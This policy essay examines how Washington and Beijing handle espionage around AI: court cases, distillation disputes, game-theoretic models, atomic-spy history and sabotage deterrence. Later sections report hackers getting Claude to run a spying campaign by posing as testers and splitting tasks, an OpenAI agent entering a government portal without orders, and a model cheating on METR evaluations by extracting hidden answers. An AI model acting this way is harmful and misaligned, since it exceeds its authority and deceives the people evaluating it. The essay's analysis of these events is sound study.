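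American law defines economic espionage by its purpose, so prosecutors had to show that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. They had evidence that he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, but he had finished uploading the files months earlier. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's view that by the time he applied, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

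Even the original convictions wouldn't have shown that Beijing sent him. Chhabria had earlier refused to dismiss the charges because the law doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. This report counts a theft as espionage only if somebody collects the information by or for a government, and even if prosecutors win their appeal, it will still be unclear whether the Chinese government had any part in this one.

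On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Noshir Gowadia got 32 years, but he had sold military secrets about stealth technology to the Chinese government.

Washington then punished companies tied to Ding as well. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and its seed investor, MiraclePlus, along with three entities linked to MiraclePlus (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it had first used that February against a Russian broker of stolen trade secrets, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). China's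 commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and threatened unspecified "necessary measures".

These sanctions fell well short of punishing the Chinese state. Ten months earlier, Washington had reportedly dropped its plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over hacking that officials did attribute to China. Now it was willing to sanction a start-up and its investors, a step that presumably put much less trade at risk.

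### Was the OpenAI recorder a case of spying?

Prosecutors say that around 28 September 2026, Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, hid a small recorder behind a television in a conference room at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Executives used the room for meetings about research, product plans and business strategy. OpenAI found the device two days later, and the FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October.

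The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, although officials suggested from the start that more was involved. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, said that the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology. Alfozan might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both, according to an October court filing described in AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026).

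Prosecutors pointed to several connections between Alfozan and Saudi Arabia. They said a Saudi military official had paid for Alfozan's wife and child to fly out of the country after the arrest. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays a Fortune report, adds that he had looked up OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company. He had also allegedly exchanged messages with a representative of the royal family, who offered him a chance to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia.

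In November, however, prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, citing the New York Times, reports that prosecutors had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. They had also found trade-secret material on his computer, which an engineer might have had a legitimate reason to possess. The judge, Alex Tse, released him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at present. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

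Saudi Arabia's consulate in Los Angeles had earlier offered to cover Alfozan's bail and promised not to give him travel documents. The offer is weak evidence either way about whether the Saudi government had sent him. Lassa Oppenheim thought a government would never intervene for its own spy, which might suggest that it had not, but consulates often help citizens who are in trouble abroad.

### What do officials suspect in the Nvidia case?

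The Nvidia case has had the most publicity but has the least proof. Alice Huang used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought chips from Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker. Some US intelligence officials suspect that China's Ministry of State Security recruited her to target Jensen Huang (no relation), then Nvidia's chief executive, with whom she had a relationship.

Beijing denies that Alice Huang is a spy. The US attorney general said on 12 November that his department had reached no conclusion, and CNN reported that officials disagreed about the strength of the evidence, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang*. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised. Singapore had investigated her over possible false declarations in server purchases, but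 not for espionage, according to Chakraborty's *Jensen Huang-Alice Huang affair*.

Jensen Huang resigned that day, but his resignation is little guide to how governments respond to spying. *Jensen Huang carried a secret for more than a year*, by Mickle, Swanson and colleagues, reports that Nvidia's board acted after a second relationship, with an employee, came to light.

The New York Times reported that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, briefed Donald Trump about the suspicion on the flight to Beijing in May 2026, and that Trump had heard about it at least once before. Reuters could not confirm this. Trump said he had not needed to act on the intelligence. He went ahead with the summit, and the suspicion stayed out of the news until late October.

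The secrecy explanation predicts this while a case stays hidden, but Trump may simply have doubted the evidence, as some of his officials did. Publicity did not lead to a rupture with China either. In November, three weeks after the story broke, Trump was still saying that he saw no point in asking China to stop spying.

### Is copying a model's answers espionage?

The accusations that have caused the most friction between the two governments concern distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A company can send a rival's model huge numbers of questions, collect the answers, and train a cheaper model to give similar ones. This copies some of the rival model's abilities without breaking into the rival's computers.

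On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of stealing secrets from American AI models on an "industrial scale" (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). That week the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies, according to Reuters' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek*. The Chinese embassy called the allegations groundless, and Trump visited Beijing three weeks later.

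The dispute intensified again in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and American officials threatened investigations and sanctions. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It also called the threats a form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms*.

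In September, US intelligence and law-enforcement officials named six Chinese entities in a joint statement, shortly before another summit (IIPLA's *U.S. Officials Accuse Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft*). The summit still took place, and the two governments agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents.

Beijing is right that distillation is common, since AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission. A congressional committee, quoted by ASIS International, found vendors on the Chinese shopping site Taobao reselling access to Claude, the American company Anthropic's model, with 50,000 transactions on the top listings. The committee called this deceptive and a breach of the companies' terms of service. But many of the buyers may have wanted a cheap chatbot rather than a model to distil.

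Distillation fits the definition of espionage poorly. The companies doing it may hide who they are, but they collect answers that American companies sell to the public. It is also unclear whether they act for the Chinese government. The committee called the conduct "state-adjacent", which is weaker than saying the state ordered it. If Beijing did order it and passed the results to Chinese companies, the practice would resemble commercial espionage. Even then, Beijing could argue that its 2015 pledge covered trade secrets, and that an answer sold to a customer is not a secret.

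Yet distillation might transfer more capability than much ordinary spying does. Kratsios doubted how much it transfers, arguing that models built this way would prove unreliable as detection improved. He had a reason to discourage people from buying them, but if he is right, the US government has less need to punish anyone.

### What has China done to protect its own secrets?

China has taken precautions too. In October 2025 it put 14 foreign organisations on a trade blacklist and forbade people in China to share data with them, the South China Morning Post reported. One was TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out how they work. The law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2025) describes the ban as part of an effort to control access to technical expertise. The ban was probably also a bargaining move, because it came on the same day as new controls on rare earths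 and shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping.

Beijing has also retaliated when the United States penalised Chinese technology companies. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which all develop AI, to its list of "Chinese military companies". Two weeks later China restricted 56 American entities, probably in response, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). This reciprocity concerns penalties, which both governments can see, and has little to do with spying. But it means Washington can expect retaliation for sanctioning Chinese AI companies, whatever the reason.

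American agencies probably spy on Chinese AI companies as well, given how openly Trump talks about spying on China. China may also fear sabotage. Politico reported that the Pentagon had created a secret office in April 2026 to develop ways to disrupt foreign weapons programmes, for example by getting rivals to install faulty parts. The Pentagon called the account untrue, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Reportedly Created Secret Tech Sabotage Unit in April*. Such work would be covert action, and Politico did not report that it targets AI companies.

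### Who protects American AI companies?

Companies do much of the work of guarding against spies. In training sessions, OpenAI has asked staff to imagine a friendly parent at a playground who turns out to be a spy, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. The company also warns them about seduction and tells them to wipe their whiteboards in case spies have recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. The White House has promised to give AI companies intelligence about distillation campaigns.

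The US government's efforts have been mixed. The Justice Department has reportedly disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which it set up with the Commerce Department in 2023 to keep sensitive technology away from hostile states. Then in October 2026 it created a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate cases against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse advanced AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. It is too early to tell whether the new task force will pursue technology theft as actively as the old one did.

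The US government's response to ordinary Chinese hacking has been similarly limited. In August it seized internet domains used by a group that allegedly sold hacking services to China's army and Ministry of State Security. The alleged victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate (The Korea Times' *US disrupts platforms allegedly used by Chinese hackers* (2026)). The seizures disrupted the group's tools but did not penalise its alleged customers.

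### Is this tolerance, or are the secrets not valuable enough?

The US government has prosecuted individuals, sanctioned a few companies, complained loudly and continued to hold summits. This counts as the usual tolerance of espionage only where the government attributes the spying to another state. American courts have not tied Ding's theft to the Chinese government, and prosecutors say they have no evidence that Alfozan worked for anyone. The Nvidia case is the only one in which officials reportedly privately suspected a foreign intelligence service and then carried on as before, and they still disagree about whether they were right.

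None of these cases shows that a rival got hold of a leading AI model either. Ding took designs for the machines that train models. Those designs are valuable but hard to use without advanced chips. OpenAI said it had no sign that anyone had improperly accessed its source code or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. We therefore can't tell from these cases how the US government would react to a more serious loss.

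Washington could have held back from retaliating against China because it feared losing access to rare earths, so the lack of retaliation doesn't show that it considers AI secrets unimportant. Xi may have expected a weak response anyway. Williams wrote in The Spectator before the May summit that Xi appeared confident that Trump was too preoccupied by his war with Iran to do much about China's activities.

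Washington could tighten security at AI companies without confronting China, so how closely it guards them is a better guide to how much it values their secrets. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, says AI companies vet their staff much less strictly than defence contractors do, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He is "90% sure" that Chinese spies already work at the AI companies, though this is only his suspicion.

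Stricter vetting would have drawbacks, since the companies employ many foreign researchers and Trump opposes rules that might slow the companies down. But governments accept such drawbacks at nuclear weapons laboratories. If Coxon's description is accurate, the US government does not yet protect AI secrets as if the balance of power depended on them.

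## Would reciprocity and secrecy still hold if AI decided the balance of power?

The usual reasons for tolerating espionage might not apply if the stolen secret were a decisive AI system.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, would be decisive only if it met two conditions. It would have to increase its owner's military power very suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that could still threaten nuclear retaliation would not be at its rival's mercy. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that superintelligence will meet both conditions, only that people who want to race for it have to assume it will. A government that made this assumption might treat spies differently,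 even if the assumption turned out to be wrong.

### Would a bigger prize end mutual restraint?

In the earlier example of two governments that spy on each other every year, a government that retaliated gained 3 once (the gain b) and lost 1 in every later year. Restraint was worthwhile as long as δ, the weight the government gave to next year relative to this one, was at least 0.75.

Now suppose the spies are trying to steal advanced AI, and retaliation might slow the thief, perhaps by cutting it off from the chips it needs to run what it has stolen. The one-off gain might then rise to 12. By the same rule, δ would have to be at least 12/13, or about 0.92.

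A patient government could still meet that standard, but a decisive prize also gives it reason to put less weight on later years, since the race might be over by then. Once one side has won, it has little need of the loser's restraint, and the loser has little left to offer or threaten. If δ would otherwise be 0.95 and the race has a 10% chance of ending each year, the effective value of δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

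| Chance each year that the race ends | Effective δ | Does restraint pay if b = 3? | Does it pay if b = 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| 3% | 0.92 | Yes | No, but only just |
| 10% | 0.86 | Yes | No |
| 25% | 0.71 | No | No |

These results rely on doubtful assumptions. Retaliation can't take back a copied file, so b rises only if the thief still needs something the victim can withhold. The example also keeps the yearly loss, L, at 1, though advanced AI might make relations with the rival more valuable too. If L rose to 4 along with b, restraint would again be worthwhile from 0.75 upwards.

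The race may also have no clear end. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Even a brilliant scientific discovery would take years of testing and manufacturing to become a real advantage. If he is right, the chance that somebody wins outright in any one year is tiny, and states' expectations of future dealings with each other would still strongly influence how they act now. He also says that Chinese experts mostly seem to see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. But he accepts that leaders who expected a sudden victory might act on that belief.

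Donald Trump talks as if AI will decide the balance of power. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In Shenzhen that November, he called the race to superintelligence winner-takes-all, according to Outlook India's *Trump*. On the same trip, he said he saw no sense in asking China to stop spying. If he meant both statements, he is a counterexample to the argument above. He may never have connected the two, or he may be so sure of the American lead that he thinks Chinese spies can't threaten it.

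### Does the leader still gain from mutual spying?

A country that is clearly ahead has less to gain from mutual spying than one that is behind. The follower can use informing espionage to learn what the leader has, and transferring espionage to get it. The leader can also learn what the follower has, but will find much less worth copying.

In the repeated-game example, L was g + c − h: the intelligence a government collects, plus the value of other cooperation, minus the harm it suffers from its rival's spying. With b at 12 and invented numbers for each side, the difference is large:

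| | g | c | h | L | Restraint pays if δ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 | 2 | 4 | −1 | Never |
| Follower | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.71 |

The leader would always retaliate here, even if it cared about next year as much as this one. But the table assumes that retaliation would end the spying on both sides. If both would keep spying despite retaliation, g and h no longer matter, L is 2 for each, and each should hold back if δ is at least 0.86. Being ahead therefore weakens the leader's restraint only to the extent that retaliation would reduce spying.

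The American lead may also be small. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site, cites scores used in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which come from a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1503, and Dola-Seed-2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 1464. With a 39-point gap, people would prefer the American model about 55% of the time.

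The commentary goes too far in concluding that the gap has more or less disappeared. People's preferences between answers are a poor measure of how well a model can hack or do research, and American companies have released much stronger models since. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending the administration's chip policy, so he had an interest in saying this.

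If the lead is short, the follower probably has some methods worth learning, so g is higher for the leader. A theft also does less harm, because copying the leader's current work can't save the follower much more time than the lead itself. Six months would matter little in a gradual competition but could decide a race that somebody was about to win.

Even a country that is far ahead needs to know whether its rival is catching up. Mazarr thinks intelligence on rivals' AI will become more important than intelligence on their armed forces, so g might be large for the leader even if its rival had nothing worth copying. This is only a weak reason to tolerate Chinese spies, though. China presumably already hunts American spies as hard as it can, so Washington might lose little intelligence by punishing Beijing.

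The leading state might also tolerate some theft because a rival that can steal its technology has less reason to attack. According to Katzke and Futerman, a rival's belief that it can still win the race is one of the few things that could keep it from attacking a superintelligence project. Stolen technology could sustain that belief. But the leading state would have to fear an attack more than losing its lead, and it would struggle to explain the policy to voters.

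### What happened when the secret was the atomic bomb?

Soviet atomic espionage is the nearest precedent. The United States had a monopoly on a weapon that many people expected to decide the balance of power, and its main rival stole the design.

Soviet agents obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, each supplied the design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Other agents supplied plans for a uranium plant, data on reactors and a tiny sample of enriched uranium. Soviet scientists copied the plutonium design for their first bomb, which they tested on 29 August 1949.

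The theft also undermined an American and British effort to buy up the world's best uranium ore. That effort had left the Soviet Union with poorer ore, which was easier to turn into plutonium than into the enriched uranium needed for a simpler bomb. Soviet scientists learned from the stolen design how to make a plutonium bomb work. Stolen AI methods could similarly weaken chip controls if they helped the thief do more with fewer or older chips.

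The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without its spies, so they saved it two or three years. Michael Gordin, another historian, thinks they may have saved no time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously, but he accepts that the spies spared them a great deal of uncertainty. The United States also helped by publishing an official account of its bomb project within a week of bombing Hiroshima.

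A difference of two or three years can matter. Having the bomb by 1950 probably made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South that year.

The punishment for the thefts fell on individuals. A British court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in prison in 1950, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953. Hall went free because prosecutors could not use the evidence against him without revealing that American codebreakers were reading Soviet cables. The United States did not break off relations with the Soviet Union over the thefts. President Truman did order work on the hydrogen bomb, but he was responding to the Soviet test and announced his decision before the police arrested Fuchs.

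Reciprocity explains little of this restraint, because the United States had few spies in the Soviet Union to protect. Timing explains more, because Fuchs confessed five months after the Soviet test, when no punishment could take the bomb away and an attack would have risked nuclear retaliation.

An earlier case is a better test because the United States still had its atomic monopoly. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that exposed a spy ring and a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, who had passed on atomic secrets. Canada, Britain and the United States kept the case secret until an American journalist reported it in February 1946. Moscow then admitted receiving some secret information but called it unimportant. Canada and Britain prosecuted the people involved, and none of the three governments broke off relations with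 Moscow.

This is some evidence that a government can tolerate spying on a decisive secret while retaliation might still do some good. But the documents revealed only a small part of the espionage, and most American officials expected the Soviet Union to need many more years to build a bomb. The affair may also have made Americans less willing to put nuclear weapons under international control, a consequence that would not appear in a count of expulsions and sanctions.

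The Soviet Union also had to build a huge industry before it could use what it had stolen. Stealing a complete AI model would be the most extreme form of transferring espionage, and a government that did so could use the model as soon as it had enough chips. The victim would have to retaliate almost at once for it to do any good, which would leave little time for quiet diplomacy.

### Can governments keep quiet about a theft from a company?

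Three governments could keep Gouzenko's defection secret for five months because they controlled both the atomic programme and the investigation. Today private companies hold the most valuable AI secrets, and a company may discover a theft before its government does.

A company might publicise the breach to warn others, to show that it takes security seriously or to get help from the government. It may also be legally required to. American rules require listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, although the attorney general can delay this to protect national security.

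But companies sometimes keep quiet about breaches. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. The New York Times reported in 2024 that executives had told the staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were wrong, their silence kept the US government from deciding whether to tolerate the espionage or punish it.

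Even a public case needn't lead to a confrontation. Trump said he did not raise the Nvidia scandal with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That same week his administration tightened controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.

The scandal may have hastened those controls, although Washington had been restricting China's access to chips for years. If it did, the administration answered public anger by protecting American technology instead of punishing the ministry it suspected. That response also carries risk, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new curbs among the things that could end the détente between the two countries.

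### How much spying by AI agents would a victim ignore?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to run much of a spying campaign. Anthropic called the hackers GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them.

The hackers told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity company testing its clients' defences, and they broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

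Some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work, so the hackers still had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical evidence others would need to verify its account. But even if Anthropic exaggerated how independent Claude was, its report describes a way to spy on many targets with few people.

That could upset the kind of tacit limit bin Oslan and Johnson modelled, in which each government ignores the other's spying as long as discovery isn't too likely. Suppose, in an example not taken from their work, that the victim has a 2% chance of discovering each operation. If a spy agency runs 10 operations a year, the victim has about an 18% chance of discovering at least one. If AI agents let the agency run 200 a year, that chance rises to 98%, and the victim discovers four a year on average. If the tacit limit were a 67%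 chance of discovery, as in one of the earlier examples, the agency would have to stop at 54 operations a year.

The agency might not stop, because extra operations would cost it very little, and it might not know where the limit was. The old limit developed when spying needed many skilled people and depended partly on a shortage of them, and nobody has negotiated a new one.

But more spying needn't lead to more confrontation. Governments already ignore a great deal of routine hacking, and they could get used to hacking by AI agents too. After Anthropic's report, a congressional committee called the company to testify, but the US government announced no sanctions on China over the campaign that year. This may be partly because the accusation came from a company. Although the campaign was public, the government had not itself blamed China, so it had no accusation of its own to follow up.

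Anthropic could watch this campaign because the hackers were using its model, but it can't see what hackers do with another company's model on their own computers. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese models were already playing a part in cyberattacks. Companies like Anthropic may therefore expose fewer such campaigns in future.

### What if nobody ordered the intrusion?

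In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal without orders. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into this portal and other websites, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Huxiu also mentions an autonomous attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The Australian intrusion wasn't espionage as defined here, because the agent was not collecting information for a government. But an intrusion may leave much the same traces whether or not a spy agency ordered it. Australia, a close American ally, had little reason to suspect a plot, but China would have more if an American agent turned up in one of its ministries. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not under deliberate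 attack.

AI can also mislead a government that is trying to judge its rival's intentions. Huxiu recounts a CNN report that American special forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in the spring of 2026 because an AI chatbot had wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear components bound for Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst noticed the error. The Pentagon declined to comment.

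A government caught spying could claim that a company's AI agent had gained access by accident, and a victim that wanted to avoid a quarrel could pretend to believe it. For a while, this excuse would make it easier to handle such incidents quietly. But if governments used it too often, victims would stop believing it even when it was true.

A government's claim that an intrusion was an accident is more credible if it comes before the victim notices the intrusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fifth of the intrusions from a rival country are accidents. If its government calls every intrusion an accident once the victim complains, the victim learns nothing from the claim and should still put the chance of an accident at 20%. But a government would hardly ever report its own spies before the victim had noticed them. If it gave early warning of half of all accidents and only 1% of deliberate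 intrusions, a victim that received a warning should put the chance of an accident at about 93%.

### Could the US-China incident channel help?

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel that could carry such warnings, and to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported on 21 September that US officials had proposed a way to flag AI incidents that threaten national security. The two governments' accounts of the agreement, given in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), differ mainly in that the White House prefers the term "super intelligence".

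In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two governments to exchange advice on testing advanced models before companies release them. Such advice might prevent some accidents, whereas the channel can only help governments deal with accidents after they happen.

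Important details are still missing. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. As of 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit began, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). War on the Rocks points out that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification, and treats it as a voluntary confidence-building measure.

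The US and Chinese governments were due to hold their next round of AI talks on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, there was no public sign that either government had used the channel.

Earlier hotlines give some reason for caution. China suspended one with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. If a hotline closes when relations worsen, the two countries can't use it when misreading an intrusion would be most dangerous. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, point to the need for regular contact before anything goes wrong.

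That contact has increased lately. Defence officials met in early November to discuss crisis communications, and again later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. But a promised memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

Even a channel that worked well would help more with accidents than with espionage. No government will use it to report its own spies. The victim's government could use the channel to protest privately, but only if it heard about the theft before the public did, and an AI company might publish the news first.

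The US and Chinese governments also have not agreed on how much spying AI agents may do. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent described this as a rule against launching any "major military operation" without a human, which would still allow an agent to copy a ministry's files on its own.

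## Would spying on a rival's AI programme calm fears or prompt an attack?

A government that fears losing a race for advanced AI will want to know how close its rival is to winning. Satellite photographs gave the United States much of what it wanted to know about Soviet missiles. But a photograph of a data centre shows only a large building that uses a lot of electricity, not what the models inside can do.

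### What could spies find out?

| What spies could learn | What it suggests about capability | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Location and size of computing sites | The most computing power the rival could put into one project | A site may serve customers instead of training new models |
| Number and type of chips | How large a model the rival could train, and how many copies it could run | Better methods can make up for fewer chips |
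| Who works on the programme | Which problems the rival takes seriously | Good researchers often fail |
| Research methods | How much the rival gets out of its chips | A method may not work at full scale |
| Unreleased models | What the rival can do now | Further training or better tools can add abilities |
| Intended use | Nothing directly, but a lot about the danger | Leaders can change their minds |

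Computing sites and chips are the easiest to observe, but they may be poor guides to progress. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter just as much. He cites DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which needed much less money and infrastructure than the leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

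Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a spy agency counts a rival's chips to within 10%, but can't tell whether the rival gets as much out of each chip as its own side does or four times as much. Its highest estimate of how much training the rival could do would still be nearly five times its lowest.

Spying on AI also blurs the line between espionage that informs a government and espionage that transfers technology to it. The best way to learn what an unreleased model can do is to run it, and a spy agency that can run it on its own computers has stolen it. A government would therefore learn most about its rival from the model itself, which the rival has most reason to protect.

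### What if the developer doesn't know either?

Even a perfect spy can't steal a measurement that the developer doesn't have. In June 2026, METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on what it did with such attempts:

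| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The lowest of the three figures is about a day and a half of work, and the highest is nearly seven weeks. METR considered none of them robust, even though it had better access than most spies could hope for, including the finished model, a version without its usual guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning. A spy who stole only one of the figures could badly mislead his government.

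METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A spy could steal these judgements, which would probably be more useful than any of the numbers. But a frightened government might not trust a rival's opinion of its own model.

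Predicting the next model's abilities is harder still. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, points out that developers haven't been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A foreign government reading their emails would face the same uncertainty, and might also misunderstand what it read.

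### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to stop any state from dominating the others through AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

It would work roughly as follows:

1. Each government watches its rivals' AI projects, through espionage at first and perhaps later through inspections.
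2. It warns them which activities would provoke sabotage.
3. If a rival goes ahead anyway, it sabotages the project, starting with covert interference and moving on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities.
4. Rivals expect this, so they avoid the most threatening projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mainly want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They argue that this is the most plausible way for one state to pull far ahead. They also think sabotage is feasible because AI companies have poor security and their data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground.

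Espionage helps a government judge when to act against a rival's AI programme, and the expectation of discovery discourages rivals from taking steps that would provoke a response, as in the models of secret weapons programmes. A state that accepted this arrangement would have a reason to tolerate some spying that reveals what its projects are doing, because a rival that couldn't see them might assume the worst. That reason wouldn't extend to the theft of an AI model.

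Nuclear deterrence has a much clearer trigger. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. AI research is more likely to become automated bit by bit, and MIRI warns that a state could creep towards full automation in steps too small to justify sabotage.

Sabotage may only delay an AI project, because a developer could restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. MIRI also cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects carried on more slowly.

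Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if the victim can't tell who did it. But they also want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. That won't work if the rival blames a software fault or the wrong country.

### Is AI progress too hard to observe?

Arnold's main objection is that governments can't see each other's progress well enough for this to be safe. They would be relying on poor proxies, might have too little time to notice a breakthrough, and would have to watch many companies at many sites. The spying itself could also cause a crisis, especially if it looked like an attempt to steal the technology.

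He describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, conclude that it was racing ahead, and sabotage it needlessly. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late. China could make the second mistake more likely by spreading false reports that its research was going badly.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They think governments could reduce mistakes by talking regularly and inspecting each other's data centres.

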